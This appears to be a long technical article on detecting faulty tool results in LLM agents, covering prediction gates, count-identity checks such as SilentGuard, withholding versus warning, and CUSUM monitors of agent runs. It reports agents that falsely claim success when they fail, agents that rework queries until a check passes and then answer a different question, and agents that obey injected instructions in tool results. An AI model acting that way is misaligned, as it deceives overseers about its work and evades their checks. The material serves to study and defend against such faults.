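If a tool is faulty, an agent that revises its beliefs after every surprising result would accept the tool's errors as facts about the world. The agent can treat a mismatch between its prediction and the result as evidence of a fault only if it has some reason to trust its prediction more than the tool.

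### The most useful calls are the hardest to predict

Agents usually call a tool because they do not know the answer. Entropy, the average surprisal a predictor expects, also measures how much information it expects to gain from the call. If entropy is zero, the agent already knows the result and learns nothing unless the tool is faulty. Higher entropy makes the call more informative but also requires a wider gate, just as a Kalman filter's innovation variance grows when its prediction is uncertain.

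Suppose an agent has just written "timeout = 30" to a file and reads the file back. It can predict the contents exactly, so any difference should raise an alarm. Now suppose it looks up the population of a city it knows only as medium-sized. It guesses 300,000, and its guesses for such cities are typically off by a factor of three. A 99% gate accepts anything from about 18,000 to 5.1 million. The gate would catch a result that was 1,000 times too large because it was in the wrong units, but not one that was double the true population.

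An agent can often predict part of a result even when it can't predict all of it. In one of Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's runs with a corrupted result, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a tool to solve x² − 11x + 24 = 0 and received only the root 8. It noted that a quadratic equation usually has two solutions, factored the expression and found the missing root, 3. Similarly, the agent in the customer-service study needed the order record for its new information, but the payment ID in that record was already in the history. A harness could gate such fields and leave the rest of the record unchecked.

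General expectations seem to help less. Tao and Yin gave agents a checklist that included valid ranges, units, filters and whether each value belonged to the right item, but did not ask them to forecast each result. They corrupted one tool result in each of 118 data-analysis tasks and ran Claude Haiku 4.5 under four policies.

| Policy | Tasks solved with a corrupted result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
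| Second attempt, without seeing the first answer | 100% |
| Second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% |
| The same check with the list of expectations | 97% |

A plain second attempt did at least as well as the checklist. It could easily succeed because the corruption affected only one result and later calls could return correct data. The comparison does not show how the checklist would perform against a lasting fault.

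Forecasts should be most useful when an agent verifies its own work, because it then knows what it should find. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) describes tests in which tools could report success when the requested change had not happened, or failure when it had. Checking the actual state against the requested one reduced wrong final claims by an average of 0.28 on the paper's utility measure across 144 matched pairs of runs. The gain was 0.48 for DeepSeek, 0.35 for Qwen and zero for GPT. In a smaller test, where only part of a requested change had taken effect, the average gain was 0.52.

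Reading back a saved file or a booking takes an extra call and provides little new information if the action succeeded. But it lets the agent compare the outcome with a narrow range of expected results, which can reveal a failure that might otherwise stay hidden.

### When the predictor shares the agent's mistake

A confident forecast can also be wrong, which can make the check reject correct results and accept wrong ones. Suppose a language model learned during training that the latest version of a software library is 3.2, but version 4.0 has since come out. If the model predicts 3.2 with near certainty, the gate rejects a working tool's correct result of 4.0. If the tool has a stale cache and returns 3.2, the residual is zero and the wrong result passes.

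A Kalman filter also rejects correct readings when its variance is too small, and the remedy is similar. The predictor should be less certain about facts that may have changed since its training. This widens the gate enough for version 4.0 to pass, but the stale version, 3.2, still passes too. The agent needs newer information to reject it.

A forecast can also repeat a mistake in the tool call. In the car-search tests, models searched for used cars when the user wanted certified pre-owned ones. A predictor that saw this call would expect a list of used cars, and the tool would return one. To catch this, the harness would have to base its forecast on the user's request instead of the call. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system that looks for this type of mistake before the call runs. Before an agent changes data, the system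 makes it state what the action should achieve and list ways it could be wrong, then tests these against the environment. This can stop a wrong call, but it does not check what the tool later returns.

In Tao and Yin's test, the second attempt did worse when the agent had seen the first answer, which may have influenced the check. However, the automatic scoring probably exaggerated the difference, because human graders who reviewed 20 of the tasks marked both methods correct on all 20.

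*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem when agents could simulate an action before taking it. In tasks with images, agents often used the simulator to confirm a guess. Because the agent wrote the instructions for the picture, the simulator could produce a plausible one that agreed with a wrong guess. The researchers suggest simulating several competing explanations and choosing the one that best fits the observation. Control engineers do much the same with a filter bank.

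An agent with access to a good predictor may not benefit from it. In the study's games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Of nine models, two had a slightly higher average success rate with the simulator, one was unchanged and six did worse. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of these tasks. Forcing models to use it lowered their performance further. The study covered only GPT-5 and older models, and it tested planning rather than the checking of results. Its findings are still a reason to have the harness compare predictions with tool results instead of leaving this to the agent.

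Che and colleagues found that a model that predicts better does not necessarily act better either. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict what it would observe in simulated household tasks. In one version, they replaced the correct observations with unrelated ones.

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| Correct observations | 57% | 37% |
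| Unrelated observations | 27% | 35% |

Training on unrelated observations ruined the predictions but preserved most of the improvement in solving tasks. An agent's success at tasks is therefore poor evidence that its predictions are good enough for a gate. An operator would have to measure the accuracy of the predictions separately, on results known to be correct.

A separate predictor trained on recorded tool results, like the one for terminal commands, at least has a source of knowledge other than the agent's memory. In simulated science tasks, training on correct observations raised the share of accurate predictions from 37% to 72%. Such a predictor still depends on the agent's history, so an earlier false statement in that history can mislead both the predictor and the agent.

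### The missing experiment

A search of recent papers found no experiment in which an agent forecast every tool result before the call and a program then used the forecasts to detect faulty results. The closest match is *SAMULE* (2025), in which an agent talking with a user predicts each reply, compares the prediction with the real reply and decides whether the difference is large enough to reconsider its plan. These steps are in the order that fault detection needs, but a surprising reply usually means that the agent has misunderstood the user, whereas a surprising tool result may mean that the tool is broken.

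The studies of terminal commands, order records and screens each lacked either faults or an alarm limit.

A direct trial would use healthy calls to set the alarm threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, then measure how many silent faults the forecasts catch at that threshold. It would need to report predictable and informative calls separately, because the average could look good if most calls were predictable, such as reading back a file. It would also need to include lasting faults, which repeating the call cannot reveal.

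## Checking tool results against each other, and acting on a disagreement

A parity relation can expose a wrong result even when nobody could have predicted the right one, because it requires only an equation that correct results satisfy. Suppose an agent asks a catalog how many records meet conditions A and B, without knowing what count to expect. Every record that meets A either meets B or doesn't, so the counts for "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to the count for A alone. If 120 records meet A and 30 of them also meet B, the correct counts are 30 and 90, which add up to 120. If the API ignores B, it returns 120 for both filtered queries, and the sum is 240 instead of 120.

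Dip and colleagues call this equation the count identity. They built it into SilentGuard, a harness that checks each tool result before the agent can use it. For a request with conditions C₁ to Cₖ, the identity is

N(C₁ … Cₖ) + N(C₁ … Cₖ₋₁ and not Cₖ) = N(C₁ … Cₖ₋₁)

where N is the count the API returns. The harness sends the two extra queries itself. The left side minus the right side is a residual in the control engineering sense, although Dip and colleagues do not use that term or "parity relation".

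The table gives worked examples of several faults, most of them from their benchmark, using an invented catalog of 400 records. In this catalog, 120 records meet A, 70 meet B and 30 meet both.

| What the API does | A and B | A and not B | A | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | 0 |
| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Treats "and" as "or" | 160 | 360 | 120 | 400 |
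| Reports at most 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adds 1 to every count | 31 | 91 | 121 | 1 |
| Ignores "not" | 30 | 30 | 120 | −60 |
| Matches only the start of B's value | 45 | 75 | 120 | 0 |

If the counts for "A" and "A and B" are both 120, this could mean that the tool ignored filter B or that all 120 records meet B. The count for "A and not B" distinguishes the two cases, since it would be 120 if the tool ignored the filter and 0 if all the records meet B.

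The last two rows show the limits of the method. In the first of them, an API that ignores "not" returns the correct count of 30 but a wrong result for the harness's own query, so the check fails even though the count is right. One equation with three readings can detect a fault but cannot isolate the wrong reading. In the bottom row, a search for "batch_1" also finds "batch_10", and the wrong count of 45 passes the check. A healthy API with different records could have returned the same three counts, so these queries cannot detect this fault.

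SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition, because if it tested only the last one and the API ignored the first in all three queries, the counts would still add up. In trials without a language model, testing one randomly chosen condition caught an ignored field in 33.3% of cases, and testing all of them caught it in 83.3%. In the remaining cases, the ignored field made no difference to the count. The full check took an average of 5.2 extra queries per filtered request. Stopping at the first failure caught as many faults and cut the average to 2.3 queries on faulty results.

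The extra queries resemble active diagnosis, since the harness changes the tool's input to reveal a fault. SilentGuard also has a simpler test of this kind, the value swap, which resends the request with a different filter value. If the count does not change, the API probably ignored the filter.

### Relations written by hand

The count identity comes from metamorphic testing, which software testers have used since 1998 to check programs whose correct output they don't know. A metamorphic relation is a property that must hold among the inputs and outputs of several runs of a program. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 93 studies, describes such a relation as a necessary condition. A violation therefore reveals a fault even if nobody knows the right output, but outputs that satisfy the relation can still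 be wrong.

Segura, Parejo and colleagues (2018) applied the method to web services in *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*. One relation is that the number of matches should not depend on how many results fit on a page. A Spotify album search violated this relation when it reported 21 matches with 20 results per page and 27 with 50. Segura and colleagues found 60 relations for Spotify and YouTube by reading the documentation. Their tests revealed 11 problems, and the developers or other users confirmed 10 of them.

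They described six general patterns to make relations easier to find. One, called "complete", applies when filters divide the results into parts that do not overlap. For example, the short, medium and long videos in a YouTube search should together make up all of the search's results. The count identity is the same pattern with two parts.

*Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (Rigger and Su, 2020) describes an earlier method that is closer to SilentGuard's. It divides a database query into three parts, because a condition can be true, false or, when a value is missing, unknown. Rigger and Su used it to find 175 bugs in systems such as MySQL and SQLite, including 77 logic errors such as wrong results. SilentGuard uses only two parts. If 10 of the 120 records had no value for B, a healthy database could return 30 and 80, and the check would raise a false alarm. The identity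 held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but the sample is small.

Software testers normally run such checks before release and report the bugs. SilentGuard runs them on each call while an agent is working, when nobody can repair the API, so the harness also needs a rule for handling bad results.

### Relations learned from healthy results

Writing relations by hand takes time, and a tool's documentation may not be enough to work them out. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, used a program that learns them from recorded runs with working tools. Besides checking that the usual fields are present and have the right type, it looks for five kinds of regularity:

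- a field repeats a value from the request
- a number is always positive
- a word always comes from a short list
- one date never precedes another
- one number always equals a fixed multiple of another plus a constant

The last kind is a parity relation between two fields of the same result. The program accepts a regularity only if it held in every example, and it requires a minimum of two to four examples, depending on the kind. In an audit on difficult tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, the learned relations flagged 79.6% of silently wrong results and 1.39% of healthy ones.

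When a result breaks a relation, the harness still passes it on but adds a note that names the broken relation and lists other tools that could do the same job. With these notes, the completion rate of four models on faulty ToolMaze tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. A fifth model completed 20 of 80 tasks, up from 5.

The list of tools seems to have produced most of this gain. Agents that received the note without the list did no better than agents that received no note, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Describing the exact violation had no detectable benefit over a general warning, but the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 18 points.

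In a simulated online shop, notes raised one model's completion rate from 41% to 55%. All of this net gain came from orders with an impossible status. The fault closest to a broken parity relation was a payment that no longer matched the total price of the items. With that fault, the model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the note. The fault seldom prevented the agent from finishing, so the note had less to improve.

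Learned relations are also limited by which regularities the program can express. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested theirs on faults modelled on incidents Wu recorded in a personal assistant. Their designer did not know which kinds of relation the program could learn. The detection rate fell to about 46%. The relations detected 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text.

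A relation within one result can't detect a count that is wrong but plausible. When Dip and colleagues applied learned relations to their count tasks, the relations raised an alarm in 3.5% of faulted runs and 6.2% of healthy ones.

A learned relation can also hold by coincidence. Dip and colleagues estimate its false alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of healthy examples in which it held. The estimate is 17% with four examples and falls to 1% with 98. SilentGuard withholds a result if the estimated rate is 1% or less and otherwise adds a warning. It treats the rate as zero for the count identity. On ToolMaze, no learned relation had more than 52 examples, so SilentGuard only warned.

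### Relations proposed by a language model

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls the source of relations the lasting weakness of metamorphic testing. People guess relations, mine them from data or collect them from crowds, and any of these methods can produce an invalid one. Mathematical optimization, the paper's own field, is an exception because theory supplies proven relations. The count identity is also reliable as long as every record either meets a condition or does not.

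A language model can propose relations from the documentation. Alonso, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025) did this in *SATORI* for 17 operations of 12 commercial APIs. The model read the name and description of each field and suggested checks, such as whether a latitude is between −90 and 90. Its F1 score was 74.3, compared with 69.3 for a program that mined checks from recorded responses. Together the two methods found 90% of the checks in a reference list, and each found some that the other missed. All of these checks concern one field at a time.

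*Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) uses several language model agents to propose relations between API calls and turn them into test programs. The agents produced working tests for two real APIs, but many REST API tests fail before they can check the relation because of crashes or documentation errors.

The most complete example is *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), in which a language model designed residuals to detect attacks on a water network with 43 signals. The model received a description of the network and a year of healthy data. It might propose, for example, that a pump's flow depends on whether the pump is on and on the pressure difference across it. A program then fitted the relation's unknown constants to one part of the healthy data and tested the relation on another. The program reported how often the relation raised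 a false alarm and whether it reacted when the program shifted a reading. The model used these reports to revise its proposals.

The finished detector was a fixed set of about 20 formulas that ran without the language model. When Claude Opus 5.5 designed it, it reached an F1 score of 87.8 on the test attacks, while the best of six statistical and neural network methods scored 50.4. In one attack, false readings from a pumping station looked normal on their own but no longer matched the pressure at a neighbouring station on the same supply pipe.

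Testing the proposals on data mattered more than the description of the plant. The score fell by 28 points when the model wrote residuals from the description alone. The model still scored 85.8 when it had the data and the testing program but almost no description and only anonymous signal names. The description helped more with isolation. The residual that raised the alarm always involved the attacked component when the model had the description, but for only 71% of attacks without it.

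An agent's harness could divide the work in the same way, with a language model proposing relations between API calls and a program keeping those that hold on recorded results. The recordings would have to be free of faults, which is hard to ensure when faults are silent. Alonso and colleagues warn that faulty responses in the recordings can make mined checks wrong. Faulty responses could also make the program discard a valid relation.

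### Silent faults in public APIs

Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research APIs by sending read-only requests. For each API, they compared the results of a query with no filter, one with the documented filter, and two or three with plausible but wrong filter names. Ten APIs accepted at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. These counts ranged from 1.6 times the correct number on iNaturalist, a wildlife database, to 691 times on ChEMBL, a database of chemicals, which returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. The other five APIs rejected the wrong names with an error.

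They tested two other mistakes. Three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a bad date. Six of the 14 APIs they could test with an oversized page request returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. The value swap caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. For ignored values, either the swap or the count identity caught all 15 test cases without a false alarm.

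The survey measured how APIs respond to mistakes, not how often agents make them. Li and colleagues used 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors to look for what predicts the response. They compared results with and without each filter, as in the people-search example, and excluded any filter that didn't change the results even when it was valid.

When the machine-readable part of the documentation stated a limit, such as a list of permitted values, all 111 violations produced an error. When only the written description stated the limit, 44 of 61 violations failed silently. In a collection of 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2% of parameters had any machine-readable limit.

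A vendor can therefore prevent some faults with little effort. In all 88 attempts at one set of tasks, models chose a word the server did not recognise. After the researchers added the permitted words to the machine-readable description, this happened in none of 89 attempts.

### Warning the agent or withholding the count

Dip and colleagues compared responses to a failed check by testing seven open-weight models on 36 tasks. Each task asked how many of 400 invented records met two or three conditions. The service returned only the count, so the agent could not inspect the records. The fault recurred on every call. The six fault types included all those in the table of invented counts except the partial match.

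| Response to a failed check | Wrong, faulty API | Correct, faulty API | No count given, faulty API | Correct, healthy API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning that names other tools | 37.2% | 9.8% | 52.9% | 82.5% |
| Warning, with permission to give no count | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Accept only checked counts, leave the bad one visible | 8.8% | 3.0% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
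| Withhold the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |
| Automatic repair | 3.0% | 57.3% | 39.7% | 83.3% |

A plain warning barely reduced wrong answers, although the agents noticed it. In a test with an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on healthy runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still tended to give a number. Telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers much further, but the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. The same permission without a check left 73.3% of answers wrong, so the agents also needed the evidence from the check.

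Another comparison separated the evidence from the ability to act on it. A language model judged each count as trustworthy or suspect.

| Judge | Wrong answers when the judge advises | Wrong answers when the harness blocks suspect counts |
|---|---|---|
| Does not see the extra counts | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Sees the extra counts | 71.2% | 6.1% |

The judge flagged 82.4% of faulted runs with the extra counts, but agents that were free to ignore its advice reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those runs. Blocking had little effect without the extra counts because the judge could not recognise a plausible wrong number.

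SilentGuard repeats a call once after a failed check. If the check fails again, SilentGuard removes the count from the response and tells the agent that the count is unverified. If the agent then answers with an unchecked count, the harness rejects the answer up to twice, then replies that the count cannot be determined. The low error rate therefore comes partly from the harness's ability to overrule the agent. Hiding the count also helps, because when it stayed visible, agents often kept changing the query until one passed the check, then reported the answer to that different question.

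The three GPT-5.6 models, which reported many wrong counts when they had no safeguard, responded very differently to warnings. The table shows their wrong answers when the API was faulty.

| Model | No check | Warning | Warning with permission | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

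On average, withholding cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. A warning was usually enough for Sol but did not help Luna. Warnings also lowered the three models' average accuracy with a healthy API from 92.1% to 71.8%, while withholding raised it to 98.1%. When the researchers told the models to run the count check themselves, 4.5% of answers under faults were wrong, but accuracy with a healthy API fell to 20.4%. Dip and colleagues think the models mostly refused to answer.

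SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. On the open models, the share of correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the fault that makes the API ignore "not". Under that fault, the original count is usually right, and the check fails because of its own query. With the other faults, the API seldom gave the agent a correct count.

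The value of withholding depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of runs had a faulty API, unguarded agents would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. The extra queries also lengthened the average faulted run from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds.

### Wrong counts that pass the check

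The 1.7% rate applies to faults that the designers anticipated. After finalizing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types and ran the harness on 36 tasks for each, without a language model. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 36, in which the check failed and the number in which each method released a wrong count.

| New fault | Check failed | Wrong, no check | Wrong, withholding | Wrong, automatic repair |
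|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches any word with the same stem | 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Mishandles empty values in "not" queries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Part of the database times out | 36 | 20 | 0 | 34 |
| Counts a record twice if it has several tags | 15 | 36 | 21 | 36 |
| Skips tied records between pages | 36 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Search index lacks some records | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Withholding reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5% of all tasks and correct answers from 38.9% to 19.0%. Every wrong count that was still released had passed the check. A wrong count can pass when an API treats related words as the same, because it does so in both the "A and B" and the "A and not B" query. Each record still falls into exactly one of the two groups, so the counts add up.

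Segura and colleagues had found the same limit with 317 artificial bugs in four small APIs. Their relations caught 302. Of the 15 they missed, eight affected every output in the same way, and seven made the API return either nothing or everything, regardless of the request. An API that always returned zero would also satisfy the count identity, since 0 + 0 = 0.

In an extreme test, Dip and colleagues built an API that inflated every filtered count and made its answers to the check's queries agree with the inflated counts. The full check caught 2.8% of these results. Detecting the rest would require a source outside the API.

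Relations also test only the request the agent sent. On six public APIs, Dip and colleagues repeated the final queries behind 60 wrong answers. The count identity would have caught only eight. It held in 38 cases because the agent had asked a different question from the one intended and the results for that question were consistent. For example, the agent might search for plain words instead of filtering a field. The other 14 queries had only one condition, so the identity did not apply.

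When a tool returns a list of records, the harness can also test whether each record meets the conditions. This can expose a record that does not belong, but not one that the API left out. On new fault types, SilentGuard reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists also fell, from 56.7% to 7.1%.

### Retrying, repairing and a controller's estimate

The responses available to a harness have rough counterparts in a plant, although the researchers who tested them do not draw this comparison.

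| Response in the harness | Counterpart in a plant | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | Alert an operator | The agent has another tool to use |
| Send the call again | Wait for the next sample | The fault soon clears |
| Withhold the result | Reject the reading | The check is reliable and the task can go without an answer |
| Repair the result | Replace the reading with an estimate | The estimate does not share the fault |

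Retrying works for a brief fault, such as a spike. On ToolMaze tasks where only the first call was faulty, a harness that sent every call twice and kept the second result completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard and 39.9% for a similar harness without retrying or SilentGuard. Dip and colleagues had predicted that SilentGuard would do about as well as retrying. When the fault lasted, all three completed 24% to 27% of tasks. Retrying also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times for SilentGuard.

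Automatic repair is closest to a controller's estimate. The harness recalculates the count through other queries and releases the new count as verified if the calculation passes its own check. It can't solve the count identity for the missing number. If the API ignores B, it returns 120 for both A and "A and not B", so subtracting gives 0 for "A and B", while the true count is 30.

On the original faults, repair gave by far the most correct answers. On new faults, 49 of its repairs were wrong but marked as verified. When part of the database timed out, repair released a wrong count in 34 of 36 tasks, although the API's first answer had been wrong in only 20. Wrong counts can pass the check if they share a fault. For example, if a fifth of the matching records in each group is missing, the counts might be 24, 72 and 96. The repaired count of 24 passes because 24 + 72 = 96, but the correct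 count is 30.

The F100 engine's estimates had better support because they came from other sensors and a model that engineers had compared with a real engine. A fault in one sensor therefore did not affect all the evidence. A harness could come closer to this by taking the replacement from a different database or tool.

The choice between repairing and withholding also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For the original faults, withholding was better only once a wrong answer did about 44 times as much harm as a correct answer did good. For the new faults, the threshold was 0.8 times. Repair is therefore attractive when operators know which faults to expect, as the engine's designers did.

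An agent can recover more easily if the check identifies the cause. In tests on nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard cut the open models' wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Almost all of this gain came from a simple check that rejected any parameter missing from the API's published list. The check returned the permitted names with each rejection, so the agent could often correct its request. In control engineering terms, this check isolates the fault, whereas the count identity only detects it.

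The parameter check cannot detect a wrong value when the parameter name is right. In a test with a wrongly formatted date on iNaturalist, every answer was wrong with that check alone. With SilentGuard, which also used the value swap, 20.0% of answers were wrong, but only 2.9% were correct. Four of the seven wrong answers passed because the live database had changed slightly between queries, which made it look as if the filter had worked.

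The engine's controller had to produce a command every 40 milliseconds, so it needed some value for a missing reading. An agent answering a question can usually wait or say that it does not know. Once it has acted on a bad result, it no longer has these options, and the harness may have to undo earlier steps and rerun them.

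## Monitoring surprise over a whole agent run

An agent that has accepted a bad tool result may behave unusually afterwards, for example by repeating the same call or losing track of its task. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, describes a monitor that checks for such behaviour throughout a run. The monitor uses the classical method almost unchanged, with a model of healthy behaviour, a scaled prediction error and a CUSUM. Dubey makes the connection explicit by citing Page's 1954 paper and calling the alarms classical change detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same connection for deployed language models in general.

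### From telemetry to an alarm

After each step of a run, the monitor records 43 numbers in three channels. Thirty-two are an embedding of the step's text, four summarise how uncertain the agent's model was about the tokens it wrote, and the other seven describe the action, including its type, its duration and whether it produced an error.

For each channel, a predictor forecasts the next step's numbers. It is an echo-state network, which keeps a running summary h of the run so far:

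h(t) = (1 − α)h(t−1) + α tanh(Wh(t−1) + Vx(t))

x̂(t+1) = a linear function of h(t) and x(t)

Here x(t) is the channel's telemetry at step t, and α sets how fast the summary changes. The matrices W and V are random and stay fixed. Dubey fits only the linear function, using only healthy runs, and the fitting takes 1.7 seconds. The summary resembles the state in an observer because each new measurement updates it, though Dubey does not make this comparison.

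The surprise of a step is the largest scaled error among the channel's numbers:

q(t) = max over i of ((x̂ᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t)) / σᵢ)²

where σᵢ is the typical error for number i in healthy runs that Dubey kept out of the fitting. The monitor averages q over several networks with different random matrices. Each term is a squared innovation divided by its variance, like the NIS of a single reading. A Kalman filter calculates that variance from its noise model, whereas Dubey measures it.

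Every step can be easy to predict even during a slow change, so the monitor keeps a separate CUSUM of standardised surprise for each of the three channels. The run's score is the largest of the three sums, because averaging all 43 numbers would dilute a shift that affected only the four uncertainty numbers. To limit false alarms to 5%, the threshold is set using additional healthy runs, so that the score rises above it at some point in 5% of them.

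In simulated data, keeping the channels separate and taking the largest sum mattered more than the choice of predictor. A conventional recurrent network did better than the echo-state network when both used the same CUSUMs, but it took 68 seconds to fit.

### Loops are easier to detect than wrong documents

Dubey's collection contains 2,823 runs by agents based on three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the monitor detected injected failures in nine sets of runs with real tools. Not every set contained every failure.

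| Failure | Share detected, by set of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17–100%, at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Agent's goal changes | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

A loop changes every step that follows, but an agent that receives a wrong document may work as it normally does with the wrong facts. To improve detection of such errors, Dubey added nine measures of the content of tool results, such as how well a result matches the query. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%, but the added measures didn't help when the corruption left the result's text unchanged.

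According to Dubey, a monitor cannot detect a wrong but well-formed number from telemetry and needs an external reference to catch it. In control engineering terms, the telemetry stays inside the healthy set despite the fault. The monitor therefore cannot replace a check on the counts from a people-search service or a catalog.

The monitor also takes time to accumulate evidence. Dubey compared it with a memoryless score that measures only how far a step lies from healthy ones. The monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than the score's when at least nine steps followed the fault, but 9 points higher when three or fewer did.

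Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, built a similar monitor for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks and ended 64 of its 71 failures by claiming success. The monitor's signals include wording that suggests the agent is stuck and the difference between the predicted and actual next screen. With a 10% limit on false alarms, its CUSUM detected 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. It worked best on tasks involving several applications, detecting 61% of failures. It detected none in document editing or the media player, where failed runs ended quickly and looked normal.

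Both monitors learn normal behaviour from successful runs. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on both successful and failed runs. With a nominal 10% limit on false alarms, it detected 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. This approach needs labelled failures, which the operator of a new agent may not have.

### Moving the monitor to another model

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC reported for the screen checker. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a probability. For one failed and one healthy run picked at random,

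AUROC = P(failed run scores higher) + ½ P(scores are equal)

Suppose two failed runs score 9 and 4, and three healthy runs score 6, 3 and 1. If each failed run is paired with each healthy run, the failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

Dubey calibrated the monitor on an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on one based on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the tasks, tools and fault-injection plan the same. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and 75% of healthy runs set off an alarm. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but left the AUROC unchanged. When Dubey refitted the monitor on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The failures were therefore detectable, but the monitor needed a model of the Llama agent's normal behavior.

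Smaller changes can do less harm. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a monitor that compares an agent's internal activations with those from successful runs. When they made the agent's output more random, the monitor's AUROC was 0.793 with the old calibration and 0.814 with a new one. In Kumar and colleagues' study, switching to a stronger planning model tripled the false alarm rate.

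A monitor with a statistical guarantee still needs recalibration. Kumar and colleagues' method for choosing a threshold keeps false alarms below the limit with 95% confidence, but only for runs like those used in calibration. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a monitor of forecasting errors with a guaranteed 5% limit on false alarms. It raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met the guarantee's assumptions, but in all 135 runs on real data without faults.

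### Good scores without useful alarms

A monitor can reach a high AUROC just by tracking the length of a run, because agents in trouble often work longer. On 660 customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.787, while counting the steps gave 0.716. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the monitor reached 0.828 and the number of tokens 0.802, a difference that could be due to chance. But as a live alarm, their monitor detected 41% of failures in runs not used to calibrate it, compared with 34% for a CUSUM on tokens alone.

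Dubey lists no comparison method that uses run length alone. A longer run gives a CUSUM more chances to reach a high value, so run length may also account for part of the CUSUM's AUROC.

The AUROC also doesn't measure how early an alarm comes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that get stuck repeating text until they reach the length limit. A rule that flagged only the last token of responses that reached the limit had an almost perfect AUROC, although by then it was too late to stop the repetition.

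A good ranking also doesn't guarantee that any practical threshold works. Gao tested a monitor for agents that had read malicious instructions in a tool result. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. On another project's collection of runs, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745, but with a 5% limit on false alarms it detected only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms would. Most of those failures ended within three steps of the first error, so the CUSUM had little to add up.

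### Most alarms are false when faults are rare

Suppose 1% of tool results are faulty, and a check flags 90% of the faulty results and 5% of the healthy ones. Among 10,000 results, 100 are faulty, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy results, so only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct.

A run of 100 calls contains 99 healthy ones on average. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is 1 − 0.95⁹⁹, or more than 99%. Gao points out that dependence between false alarms can change this chance greatly. If the same few runs caused all the false alarms, the share of affected runs could be as low as 5%.

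The table shows the effect of a stricter threshold when errors are independent and Gaussian and a fault shifts a result by 3.2 standard deviations. Under these assumptions, the first threshold detects 90% of faults.

| Healthy results flagged | Faults detected | Flags that are right | 100-call runs with a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 15% | 99% |
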